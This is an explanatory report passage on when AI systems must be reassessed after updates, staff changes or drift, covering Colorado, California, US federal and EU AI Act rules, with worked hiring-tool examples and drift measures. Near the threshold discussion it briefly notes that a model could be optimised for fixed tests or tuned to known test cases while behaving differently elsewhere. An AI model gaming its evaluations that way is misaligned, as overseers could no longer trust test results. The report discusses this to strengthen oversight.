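The new law instead regulates what providers tell deployers. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a provider must notify each deployer of a material update "within a reasonable time". An update is material if the provider knows, or reasonably should know, that it is likely to materially affect the system's stated intended use, or its outputs or performance in a way relevant to that use. Changes to default settings and documentation can qualify, but routine maintenance and minor bug fixes don't. The provider must also report changes to the system's limitations or risk mitigation. It may use public release notes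 for this, but only if it tells each deployer directly that they are available.

This law does not require a deployer that receives such a notice to reassess anything. For at least three years, the deployer must keep the records it needs to show compliance, which may include version numbers and changes to mitigations. If the system contributes to a decision against someone, that person can ask for human review, to the extent that it is commercially reasonable.

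Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If a violation can be fixed, the deployer or provider normally gets 60 days to fix it, but the attorney general need not allow this time for knowing or repeated violations. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general has only promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Because the promise doesn't bind future enforcement, as Crenshaw points out, a company that plans to be late is still taking a risk.

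Colorado's separate privacy rules, set out in the September 2024 text of the Colorado Department of Law's *Code of Colorado Regulations*, also require organisations to review data protection assessments as often as is appropriate for the data and the risk. For profiling that feeds into decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, *4 Colo. Code Regs. § 904-3-8.05* requires a review at least once a year, with a new evaluation of fairness and disparate impact (unequal effects on different groups). A modification that materially changes the level of risk counts as a new processing activity, and the assessment must reflect it.

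Colorado's privacy act doesn't treat job applicants as consumers, so its annual review requirement doesn't apply to the shoe retailer's hiring tool. The requirement matters more for companies that profile customers, for instance to decide who may rent a flat. A company should check for exemptions and later amendments before relying on the rule.

| Rule and who must act | Trigger | Time limit | Recipient | Sanction | Status in December 2026 |
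|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments: businesses under the state privacy act | Fixed date; material change | Three years; 45 calendar days after the change | Yearly summary to the CPPA; full reports on demand | Remedies of the privacy act | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Canada's directive: federal departments | Department's schedule; change in functionality or scope | None stated | The public, for final results | None in the review clause | Covers federal systems; check the current text for the approval step |
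| M-25-21: US federal agencies | Agency's schedule; significant modification | Set by the agency | Official who accepts the risk; OMB on request | Agency must stop non-compliant use | Practices due since 3 April 2026; check for a replacement |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189: providers | Material update or change in intended use, limitations or mitigation | "Reasonable time" | Each deployer | Action by the attorney general, usually after 60 days to cure | Starts 1 January 2027 |
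| Colorado privacy rules: controllers | Fixed date for significant profiling; material change in risk | One year; none stated for a change in risk | None stated in the rule | Enforcement under the state privacy act | September 2024 text; check for amendments |

### Calendars and events compared

A fixed review date is most useful when a risk grows slowly. As the new vocational diploma spreads, for example, nobody has a reason in any particular month to reopen the assessment. A scheduled review makes someone compare current conditions with those described in the original assessment, even if each year's changes looked too small to matter.

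How much this helps depends on the interval between reviews. In the earlier example, losing a recruiter increases wrongful rejections by 180 a year. The following figures assume that a review fixes the problem at once. If the recruiter leaves at a random point between reviews and nobody notices, the problem lasts 18 months on average under a three-year cycle, and 270 more people are wrongly rejected. With an annual review, the figure is 90. If someone notices immediately and the organisation takes the full 45 days to act, it is about 22.

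The event trigger does much better in this example, but only if someone notices the change. If that happens half the time, a rule that combines the 45-day limit with a three-year review leads to about 146 additional wrongful rejections on average, compared with 56 if the scheduled review is annual. The two triggers work best together, and the scheduled review needs to be more frequent where an organisation is bad at noticing change. California is right to combine them, but three years seems too long for software that a provider can update every month.

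When reviews are frequent, an employee who must renew forty assessments by the end of December will be tempted to change the dates and confirm that nothing else is different. California's wording leaves room for this because a business must update the assessment only "as necessary". Colorado's privacy rule is harder to satisfy by copying the previous assessment, since each annual review must include a new evaluation of fairness. Deployers elsewhere could do something similar by requiring at least one new measurement in every scheduled review.

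Event triggers focus effort on systems whose risk has changed, so a stable system needs little work and one that changes often gets more attention. But the organisation has to learn of the event, and it is usually the provider that knows about a software update. California sets a deadline for updating the assessment but does not expressly require software updates to be announced, while Colorado's new law will require the announcement but not a reassessment. A company that uses the same tool in both states could begin updating its Californian assessment when it receives the Colorado notice. Neither state's rules on updates would alert it to a resignation in its own recruitment team, so it still needs the kind of monitoring that M-25-21 requires.

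### One update under two rules

The shoe retailer in California finishes its risk assessment in August 2026 and starts using the hiring tool in September, with no human review of rejections. A US federal agency uses the same tool as a principal basis for choosing whom to interview. On 1 March 2027 the provider installs an update that lowers the scores of people with career gaps. Neither customer learns of this until 20 April, when an applicant complains publicly.

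The update is a material change for the retailer because it makes wrongful rejections more likely for these applicants. The retailer had to update the assessment by 15 April, so it will already be five days late when it starts. It must still finish as soon as it can, but no provision expressly requires it to suspend the tool in the meantime. If nobody had complained, the next compulsory review would have been in August 2029, after more than two years of lower scores.

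The update is a significant modification because the federal agency's earlier tests are now misleading, so the agency must follow the reassessment procedure in its own impact assessment. It hasn't missed a fixed deadline, but it must explain why its monitoring missed the change for seven weeks. If it can't bring its use of the tool back into line with the minimum practices, it must stop using the tool.

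## Noticing that the risks have changed

The person responsible for an assessment is often not the first to learn that a risk has changed. At the city, the IT department gets the provider's release notes, the recruitment manager knows that a recruiter has left, and applicants write to the complaints address. If the data protection officer is responsible for the assessment, she may hear none of this unless the city tells its staff to pass it on.

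### Signals and their owners

The table lists eight kinds of information that can reveal a change. Each needs an owner, a named employee who checks it at set times and reports to the person responsible for the assessment. The owners below are suggestions for the city, and in a smaller organisation one person could own several kinds.

| Signal | What it catches | What it misses | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
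| Provider notices | Updates, newly found limitations, revised instructions | Unannounced changes, and anything that happens at the city | Contract manager |
| Version checks | A new version number, or new scores for old test cases | Changes in applicants or staff | IT department |
| Input and output statistics | Shifts in the applications or in the spread of scores | Whether anyone is worse off | Data analyst |
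| Complaints and appeals | Harms that nobody thought to measure | People who don't know that software rejected them | Complaints officer outside the recruitment team |
| Overrides by staff | Disagreement between recruiters and the tool | Mistakes that recruiters share or never see | Recruitment manager |
| Incidents | Severe or sudden failures, including at other customers | Small harms spread over many people | Risk manager |
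| New law or guidance | Changes in what the city may do | Changes in the facts | Legal department |
| Changes in who is affected | New groups among the applicants | Characteristics that the city doesn't record | Equality officer |

Owners should pass on anything unusual, even if it looks minor, because they can't see what the other owners have found. Suppose the March update raises the tool's rate of wrongful rejections from 4 to 6 per cent. With two recruiters checking every rejection, the update would add 50 wrongful rejections a year. Losing one recruiter without the update would add 180. Both changes together would add 320, more than the two separate increases combined, because the tool would make more mistakes while the city checked fewer of them. Deciding whether a change is material is a separate step, and whoever does it needs all of these facts.

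A fall in the number of overrides can make the tool seem to have improved when fewer rejections are being checked. The city's two recruiters together overturned 300 rejections a year, and after one resigned, the other overturned 120. The manager should divide overrides by the number of rejections checked. If the two recruiters checked all 10,000 of the tool's rejections each year and the remaining one checks 4,000, the rate is 3 per cent in both cases. But if she hurries and catches only half of the mistakes in the rejections she checks, the rate falls to 1.5 per cent even though the tool is no better.

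Complaints depend on people knowing that software played a part. Article 26(11) of the AI Act should help, since it will require deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. The complaints officer should send a test message to the complaints address every month and count successful appeals separately, because someone has already confirmed the mistake in each of them.

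A new group of applicants is harder to notice if the application form doesn't ask about the relevant characteristic. If the city doesn't record age, it could estimate it from the year people left school, provided data protection law allows that use. Local news can also be quicker than statistics, since an equality officer who reads that a factory is closing can expect a new group of applicants.

### What suppliers disclose about updates

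Even the provider of a hiring tool may not know that something has changed. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines recruitment tools that use another company's general-purpose model, the kind behind a chatbot, to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The tool's provider is responsible for complying with the AI Act but depends on the model's supplier for technical information. If that information is incomplete, the deployer may struggle to oversee the tool.

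*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) investigates how much model suppliers publish about changes. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience without public disclosure. A supplier can make such a change without altering the model itself, for example by changing the model's hidden instructions, a safety filter or the rule that decides which model answers a request.

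The study covered nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. One person scored each company on 29 questions about topics such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations. The scorer used public documents and ordinary access to the services, plus archived pages where the current documents were insufficient or had changed. A co-author then audited the evidence. The average score was 16.4 out of a possible 37 points, and totals ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

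| Practice | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in model names | 9 |
| Keeps a public changelog | 8 |
| Publishes safety results as figures | 7 |
| Documents how customers can fix an exact version | 5 |
| Documents changes in the behaviour of existing versions | 4 in the text, 3 in the scores |
| Lists which exact version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in its changelog | 2 |
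| Names the exact version it evaluated for safety | 1, in part |
| Lets outsiders match the model in use to its safety evaluation | 0 |

Most of these companies publish a good deal about safety, but an outsider can't connect the results to the model customers use. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, discusses "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but customers can request dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't specify which dated version OpenAI tested.

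A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A hiring tool that requested the model by that name would have received new versions without any change to its own code.

Abraham and Bucknall also assessed seven companies that host models, such as Amazon and Microsoft, against four criteria of their own. Six met three of the criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. The same model can behave differently on different hosts. Microsoft, for instance, applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Another host, Replicate, identifies each model version by a code computed from its contents, so customers can later check that they are still getting the version they tested. This is strong evidence that such checks are technically possible.

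The paper proposes replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers:

- A capability trigger applies when a model's test results or its pattern of refusals shift beyond a set threshold, or when it gains a dangerous ability. The supplier must then carry out a full new evaluation.
- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a threshold. The supplier must then update its documentation.
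- A component trigger applies when the supplier changes a part around the model, such as its instructions, filters, tools or search functions. The supplier must then log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

The thresholds are only illustrations, and the proposal concerns the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so it creates no duty for the provider of a hiring tool. The component trigger seems the easiest of the three to put in a contract, because a supplier knows when it has replaced a filter and the parties don't have to agree on how large a change in behaviour is too large.

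The scores measure public disclosure, so a low score doesn't prove that a company tests its updates badly or makes many of them. The study also didn't count silent updates, and its evidence that models change under a fixed name comes largely from changes the suppliers announced. No second person repeated the scoring, and limited access to Meta's service made some of the company's practices impossible to verify. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that the triggers could miss changes if suppliers optimised a model for the fixed tests while its behaviour changed elsewhere.

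A deployer can run a small version of the drift trigger itself. The city could write 200 fictional applications, including pairs that differ only in a career gap, and put them through the tool every month. This test would reveal the effect of the March update even if the provider had not announced it, because one application in each of those pairs would score lower than before. Some tools give slightly different scores each time, so the city should first repeat the test a few times to learn the normal variation. It should also check whether its contract allows this testing. Six of the nine model suppliers restrict benchmarking, directly or through broader clauses about competing products, and a tool's provider may have similar terms.

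### Updates that users can't interpret

Even a deployer that receives notice of an update may not understand what the update means for its own decisions. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) uses the term in its title for cases in which expert users can't explain why the same input now produces a different output. Suppose a recruiter has learned over two years that the tool's low scores are usually right for accountants and often wrong for drivers. After an update, she may keep relying on that experience, although it comes from a version the city no longer uses.

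The paper distinguishes several causes. The provider may not have kept the records needed to compare the versions. The records may exist, but the user may not be able to consult them in time, as when a doctor has no chance to read technical documentation during an emergency. Or the user may have the right document but find it too technical or detailed to act on.

Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for deciding which changes to disclose to which users. Announcing every update would make the last problem worse, because users would have to find the few important changes among many trivial ones. If the provider stopped all updates, the system would gradually become less suited to its surroundings. Ferrario and Hatherley regard the Act's concept of substantial modification, a change that requires a new conformity assessment, as too coarse for deciding what to disclose. A provider can make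 many updates that don't meet that definition but still affect how much users should trust the outputs. The paper's argument is conceptual, with a medical example as illustration, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

For the city, this means one notice won't suit everybody. The recruiters may need only a warning to take extra care with low scores for people with career gaps. The person responsible for the assessment needs the version number, the date, the reason for the update and the results before and after it for each affected group. She should also ask for results from the city's own applications where possible. According to the paper, copies of the same system can behave differently at different sites, so an average over forty customers may hide a problem at one of them.

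### A measure of drift

Statistics can reveal changes that nobody announced. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares how people are spread over a set of bands at two different times. For each band, an analyst calculates the following and then adds up the results:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if no share has changed and grows as the shares move apart. Suppose a benefits office uses a tool to score 10,000 claims a year for signs of fraud, and investigates everyone in the high band.

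| Score band | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new ÷ old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.063 |

Analysts usually treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable, so 0.063 would raise no alarm. But the high band, which leads to an investigation, has grown by half, and the office now investigates 3,000 people a year instead of 2,000. If an investigation delays payment, the change could be serious for another 1,000 people. The office should therefore also set an alarm on the number of people in that band.

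The 0.1 threshold is a convention with no legal status, and it does not change with the number of cases. With three bands and a large set of old data, chance produces an average index of about 0.1 for 20 new cases. For 10,000 new cases, the average is about 0.0002, so a result of 0.063 almost certainly reflects a real shift. An office that relies on the threshold will therefore get false alarms if it has few cases and miss real changes if it has many.

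The old shares should come from the period that the assessment describes. If the shift in the table happened in ten equal monthly steps and the analyst instead compared each month with the one before, every result would be below 0.001.

Drift statistics compare one set of data with another, so none of them measures harm to people. Suppose an update to the hiring tool moves 500 people with career gaps from the middle band to the low band and 500 other people in the opposite direction. The share in each band stays the same, so the PSI is zero, although 500 people now have a worse chance of an interview because of a career gap. If instead a training scheme brings in better-qualified applicants and the shares change from 50/30/20 to 30/30/40, the PSI is 0.24, but perhaps nobody is worse off. Comparing rejection rates for people with and without career gaps would expose the first problem, but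 the city would still have to find out whether the rejections were mistakes.

### Errors that the records don't show

An organisation can't tell whether a decision was a mistake until it learns what happened afterwards, which may take a while. When a bank lends money in March, it may not learn until the following year which borrowers can't repay. If an update in March made the bank's scoring tool less accurate, a June report on defaults would still mostly cover loans made before the update.

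Some outcomes are never observed, such as whether the people the bank refused would have repaid, or how the applicants the city rejected would have done the job. If the hiring tool's rate of wrongful rejections rises from 4 to 6 per cent, the people the city hires may still perform as well as before. A report based on their performance would make the tool appear to be working properly, because it would leave out everyone the tool had wrongly rejected.

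The city can estimate the hidden errors by having recruiters examine a random sample of rejections without seeing the tool's scores, which might influence them. The sample has to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. If 4 per cent of rejections are mistakes, a sample of 200 should contain about 8, and at 6 per cent about 12. But a sample of that size would contain 12 or more roughly one time in ten even if the rate were still 4 per cent. In a sample of 1,000, the expected numbers are 40 and 60, and chance would hardly ever produce that difference. Recruiters make mistakes too, so the result estimates how often they disagree with the tool. Two recruiters should therefore judge the doubtful cases.

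### What deployers and providers must report

Article 26(5) of the AI Act, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, requires the deployer to pass its monitoring findings on to the provider where relevant. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system according to the instructions may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. It must also suspend use of the system.

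Almost every high-risk system presents some risk to fundamental rights, so this can't mean that every risk requires suspension. The Act borrows the term from EU product law, where it refers to risks beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, so the residual risk the city accepted in its assessment is a useful comparison. The wording also fits a fault in the tool better than a shortage of staff. If the city no longer has enough recruiters for the oversight the instructions require, it isn't using the tool according to the instructions, which is itself a breach.

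Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months. That is too short for a city that reviews its assessment every December, because the logs from before the March update will be gone by then. The city should keep its logs for longer if data protection law allows. Financial institutions follow the record-keeping rules in financial services law, and they meet the monitoring duty by complying with that law's rules on internal governance.

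Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system. The provider must actively collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance for as long as it is in use, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers, but Article 72 doesn't oblige them to send any and, like Article 9, doesn't require the provider to share its findings with them. The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan. The July amendment replaced a planned binding template for this plan with guidance, which the Commission must issue by 2 September 2027.

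The European Commission's *Article 73* sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents. The provider must report to the authority of the country where the incident occurred as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system or the reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident normally, 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The provider may send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authority. If it can't reach the provider, it must report the incident itself.

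After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A deployer that wants a quick repair should save its logs and test results first, since a new version may make the fault impossible to reproduce.

Serious incidents include breaches of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights, and the Act doesn't require these breaches to be large. However, the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would limit reporting to breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", so that authorities don't receive reports that need no action. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their gender or ethnicity and a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods.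 The harm can be indirect, as when an employer considers only the applications that passed a recruitment tool's first check.

The March update might qualify, because lower scores for people with career gaps could amount to indirect sex discrimination if women have gaps more often than men. The loss of the recruiter probably wouldn't qualify, even though it leads to 180 more wrongful rejections a year, because a wrongful rejection isn't necessarily a breach of equality law. The draft also excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors. A lack of incident reports is therefore poor evidence that the risks are unchanged.

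When the same company develops both a general-purpose model and the system based on it, incident reports go, with some exceptions, to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office must pass the information to the authority in the provider's country, which may not be the country where the harm occurred. So a deployer shouldn't assume that its own authority has heard about an incident from the provider.

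The incident guidance was due by August 2025. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after the July 2026 amendment. According to the page, incident reporting starts on the same postponed dates as the other rules on high-risk systems, in December 2027 and August 2028. The Act is less clear, because the provision that postpones the deployer's duties doesn't mention Articles 72 and 73. On a literal reading, those Articles have applied since 2 August 2026. The later dates make more sense, since the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until then.

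## Deciding whether a change is material

Once the owners have passed on what they noticed, the person responsible for the assessment has to decide whether the change is material, meaning that at least one of the assessment's conclusions no longer holds. For example, the assessment might have concluded that 100 wrongful rejections a year are acceptable, or that older applicants are at no particular disadvantage. The size of the update is a poor guide, because a provider can rewrite much of the software without altering any decisions, and changing one setting can move hundreds of people from the interview list to the rejections.

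### Four questions in order

The laws on reviews leave the method largely to the organisation. A reviewer can work through these questions:

1. Which assumption in the assessment has changed?
2. Does the change alter how likely, severe, widespread or reversible a harm is, or who suffers it?
3. Do the safeguards still keep the risk within what the organisation accepted?
4. Could this change add up with earlier small ones?

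Starting with assumptions lets the reviewer dismiss irrelevant changes quickly. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report mainly about the misuse of AI, supports this approach. Participants didn't agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally agreed that a fixed calendar isn't enough and that new evidence should prompt an update. The report gives the failure of a core assumption as one example.

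If the reviewer finds no matching assumption, the assessors may have made one without writing it down. The city's FRIA doesn't mention applicants' faces or voices because the tool only read text when the city bought it. If the provider adds a feature that scores video recordings, the unwritten assumption that the tool only reads text is no longer true.

The second question separates several kinds of harm because a change can make harm worse without increasing the number of mistakes. If the city starts making rejected applicants wait a year to reapply, the tool makes no more mistakes than before, but each wrongful rejection lasts longer.

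After a software update, the reviewer can look for the people affected by running the same test cases through both versions. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language-model systems safely, uses a simple measure:

D = test cases with a different outcome ÷ all test cases

Suppose 12 of the city's 200 fictional applications get a different outcome, so D is 6 per cent. Six move from interview to rejection and six move the other way, so the number of interviews stays the same. If all six new rejections are people with career gaps, the reviewer knows which group the new rejections affect. The new outcomes may be better, so a value above zero isn't a fault in itself, but the comparison shows which cases to read. *RADE* also recommends testing each update on fresh cases that differ from the old ones. D doesn't count changes that leave the outcome the same, such as a rejection letter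 that now gives the wrong reason.

For the third question, the reviewer needs to know whether the safeguards described in the document are actually in place. In its *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment Explainer* (2026), adopted for consultation in March, the European Data Protection Board asks controllers to grade safeguards as planned, partially implemented or implemented. The top grade requires evidence that the measure works in live use, and a reviewer should rely fully only on safeguards with that grade. The evidence should date from after the change, because recruiters who were good at spotting the old version's mistakes may miss the new version's.

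A safeguard can also become inadequate even if its performance doesn't change. After the March update, two recruiters who catch the same share of mistakes as before would miss 150 a year instead of the 100 the city accepted.

The fourth question keeps small changes from accumulating unnoticed. Suppose the city ignores any change that adds fewer than 15 wrongful rejections a year, and four updates add 10 each. None reaches the limit, but together they raise the yearly total from 100 to 140. The reviewer should therefore measure change from the last time someone accepted the risk, not from the previous update. The combined harm may also exceed the sum of the separate effects, as it did with the update and the lost recruiter.

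Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, suggests a periodic check on whether small updates have added up, but warns that it would create extra work. The paper comes from CERRE, a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. To stop banks from splitting changes to their credit risk models, the draft rules in the European Banking Authority's *Final Report on RTS on assessing materiality of IRB model changes* (2026) require a bank to assess simultaneous changes to a model as one change. The bank must also group changes of the same kind, unless it phases them in over more than a year under a plan it has reported to its supervisor.

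### Three possible outcomes

| Outcome | When to choose it | Reason | Example at the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note it | Every conclusion still holds, including for each affected group | More analysis wouldn't change a decision, but a later reviewer needs the note to add up small changes | The provider corrects spelling mistakes on the results screen |
| Update part | The change undoes a conclusion that the city can re-examine separately | The rest of the analysis is still sound | A recruiter leaves, and wrongful rejections rise from 100 to 280 |
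| Reassess in full | The purpose, the people affected or the basic design has changed, or nobody can tell how far the effects reach | Most conclusions rest on a use that no longer exists | The city starts using the tool to choose staff for promotion |

An immaterial change can still make a sentence in the FRIA wrong. Under Article 27(2), the city should then correct the sentence as well as note the change.

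A partial update needs less analysis than a full one, but someone equally senior may need to make the decision. When the recruiter leaves, the reviewer can recalculate the number of wrongful rejections in an afternoon, but shouldn't accept the higher number on the city's behalf by choosing a convenient outcome from the table.

Sometimes the reviewer can't answer one of the four questions, for instance because the provider won't explain what an update changed. The EBA tells banks that are in doubt to choose the most serious category that might apply. This is a sensible default for other organisations too, since it gives them a reason to press the provider for an explanation.

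### Where changes occur

Schnurr distinguishes changes to the model, to the system around it, to the safeguards and to the organisation. He proposes this typology for official guidance on substantial modification, but deployers can also use it as a checklist. An impact assessment needs a fifth category, context, for changes in the population, the law or the use of the system while the software stays the same.

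| Layer | Probably not material | Probably material |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider retrains the tool on the past year's applications, and error rates stay the same for every group | The provider replaces the underlying general-purpose model, and wrongful rejections rise among people with career gaps |
| Surrounding system | The results screen has a new layout with the same information | The tool starts scoring video recordings of applicants |
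| Safeguards | The complaints address changes, and messages to the old one still arrive | The provider removes a filter that sent unclear applications to a recruiter without a score |
| Organisation | A recruiter leaves, and a trained replacement starts at once | A recruiter leaves, and 60 per cent of rejections go unchecked |
| Context | Applications rise by 5 per cent with the same mix of people, and the recruiters keep up | Managers start using the scores to decide promotions |

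The layer of the system where a change is made doesn't determine whether the change is material. Retraining is routine maintenance, but Schnurr notes that it can shift performance between demographic groups. Schnurr also describes a personnel department that adjusts the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off through the provider's settings page. This may change the risk even though nobody has changed any code or training data.

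One event can affect two layers. PANELFIT mentions new methods for identifying people in anonymised data. If the city shares anonymised applications with researchers, a new method of this kind changes the context and also defeats a safeguard, even though the city has changed nothing.

The legal test for substantial modification doesn't replace the four questions. A change may not require a new conformity assessment from the provider but still require the city to redo part of its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

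### The proposal for "material model change"

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes a test for US public agencies that use AI. An agency often has to give public notice and invite comments before it amends a rule. If it updates the software that applies the rule, it may change who receives a benefit without changing a word of the rule. Requiring the full procedure for every update would stop agencies from improving their systems, so Caputo would require extra steps only for a "material model change", one that significantly affects outcomes, reasoning or the people concerned. Four factors guide the decision:

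- **Outcomes.** The update changes the share of applications that succeed, or how approvals and refusals fall across protected groups.
- **Reasoning.** Different facts now determine the result.
- **Populations.** The system becomes better for some people and worse for others.
- **Architecture.** The agency replaces the basic structure of the model instead of retraining it.

The factor about reasoning covers changes that outcome statistics don't show. Caputo gives the example of a disability benefits system that relied heavily on work history but, after retraining, relies on medical evidence. Suppose it approves 60 per cent of claims both before and after. The approval rate would not show this change, but a claimant who follows old advice and sends detailed employment records may now be refused for lack of a doctor's letter.

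To detect such a shift, Caputo suggests running the same cases through the system before and after retraining and comparing the activity inside the neural network. The comparison may be hard to interpret, since a retrained network could represent the same reasoning differently. An agency could also change one fact at a time, such as by removing the doctor's letter from a test claim, and see whether the decision changes. This doesn't require access to the inside of the model.

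The architecture factor fits less well with the others because it concerns the kind of update rather than its effects. It is more useful as a reason to test carefully than as proof that a change is material.

Under Caputo's proposal, an agency would have to update its file on the system after a material change, give notice and explain the expected effects. Caputo describes this as lighter than the full procedure for amending a rule, with more required for more significant changes. But Caputo also argues that an agency whose update alters the standard it applies has amended its rule and should follow the existing procedure for amendments. Agencies would need to know which procedure applies, and the proposal doesn't define the boundary precisely.

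The proposal isn't law, and it covers only changes to models. It wouldn't cover a benefits office dismissing half its caseworkers, although the federal memorandum M-25-21 already counts changes in the context of use. A deployer could use the proposal's factors on outcomes, reasoning and populations to answer the second triage question, and apply them to changes in any layer.

### When one update affects other systems

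An update can be harmless in the system that receives it and still cause problems elsewhere. Schnurr describes a hypothetical hospital that uses four AI systems from different providers:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before an operation.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic during the operation, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
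- System C watches patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they get worse. It reacts to smaller changes in patients whom A rates as high-risk, and to larger ones in low-risk patients, so that staff don't face too many false alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of C's estimate that a patient will get worse.

A's provider recalibrates it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The provider had planned for this type of update, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But B and C still interpret A's ratings as they did before, and their providers tested them with the old ratings.

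Some invented figures show how this could cause harm. Among 1,000 elderly patients, the new version moves 150 from high risk to low risk, and 12 of those 150 get worse after surgery. Suppose C gives a timely alarm for 90 per cent of such patients on its sensitive setting and 70 per cent on the other. On average, C would have missed about one of the 12 before the update and would miss between three and four after it, even though A is more accurate and C is unchanged.

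The hospital may also gain from the update, because staff will face fewer false alarms and may respond faster to real ones. The hospital can't tell from A's test results which effect is larger, but it could run past patients' records through the whole chain with both versions of A and compare the alarms, suggested doses and discharge plans.

The first triage question reveals the problem only if somebody has recorded that C depends on the meaning of A's ratings. A's provider may not know that C exists, and C's provider may not hear about the update. The hospital is best placed to know how the systems connect, so it should list which outputs feed into which systems and treat an update to one system as a possible change to every system downstream. In this case it should at least redo the parts of its assessments that rely on A's ratings and ask the providers of B and C whether those systems'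 settings are still suitable. Schnurr considers it unsettled how the law should divide responsibility among the companies involved.

### Numerical thresholds or case-by-case judgement

A numerical threshold makes the decision predictable. If the city decides in January to reopen its assessment whenever estimated wrongful rejections exceed 120 a year, the provider and the recruiters know what to expect. The threshold also protects the reviewer from pressure, because a manager who dislikes the extra work can't easily argue that 280 is close enough to 100.

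Banking provides an example of numerical thresholds for model changes. Banks with permission to use their own credit models calculate a risk-weighted total of their lending, which helps to determine how much capital they must hold. Under the EBA's draft rules, a bank needs approval for a model change that lowers this total by at least 1.5 per cent for the whole group, or by at least 15 per cent for the lending the model covers. A fall of at least 5 per cent for that lending requires two months' notice. Some changes, such as replacing a simple linear model with a neural network, need approval regardless of their effect on the total.

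The EBA considered using the figures alone and estimated that this would have removed about 70 per cent of the changes classified as material over the previous three years. It judged that reduction unwarranted. The figures may not reveal a fundamental change in how a model ranks borrowers until another stage of the business cycle. Lower thresholds would have caught more changes, but most of the additional ones would have been false positives.

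The EBA also found that the existing list of changes that always need approval was too long. Banks complained that approval sometimes took several years, which delayed improvements to their models. The draft therefore keeps a shorter list and relies more on the figures. This is better evidence than most of what is cited in the debate about AI, although it concerns banks' capital and not harm to applicants. The past cases also came partly from a period when banks were repairing many of their models, so they may not be typical.

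A provider that knows the test cases can game a threshold by tuning the tool to them. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, which they expect to reduce the problem but not remove it. An organisation can also loosen the threshold itself. The EBA's draft requires a bank to give advance notice when it makes its checks on a model clearly more lenient, for example by dropping a test without replacing it. At the city, whoever accepted the residual risk should approve any loosening of the threshold.

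Case-by-case judgement can also be abused, perhaps more easily, because a reviewer who wants to avoid work can describe almost any change as minor.

Averages can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 1,000 of the city's 10,000 qualified applicants have career gaps. An update raises the tool's wrongful rejections from 40 to 120 in this group and lowers them from 360 to 280 among everyone else. The overall rate stays at 4 per cent, so the update wouldn't trigger a threshold based on that rate, even though the rate for people with career gaps has tripled.

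Separate thresholds for each group solve this problem only when the groups are large enough. If 50 qualified applicants a year have foreign diplomas, an error rate of 4 per cent means an average of two wrongful rejections a year. An alarm set at four would go off in about one year out of seven even if the error rate had not changed. When it does, a reviewer should read the four applications. If the tool misread the same diploma each time, the city has found a fault, even if the number of errors is within the range expected by chance.

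Results near a threshold cause another difficulty. Ferrario and Hatherley propose dividing a system's performance into a few levels, so that small movements within a level don't lead to a reassessment. In their illustration, the top level starts at an accuracy of 90 per cent. A system whose accuracy alternates between 89.9 and 90.1 per cent would then change level repeatedly, which is the same problem they attribute to a smooth scale. The city could wait for two poor results in a row before reopening the assessment, unless the possible harm is too serious to wait.

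No single method yields the right measures and thresholds, and organisations must justify their choices case by case. Setting a threshold therefore still requires judgement, but people can exercise it before they know which answer would be convenient.

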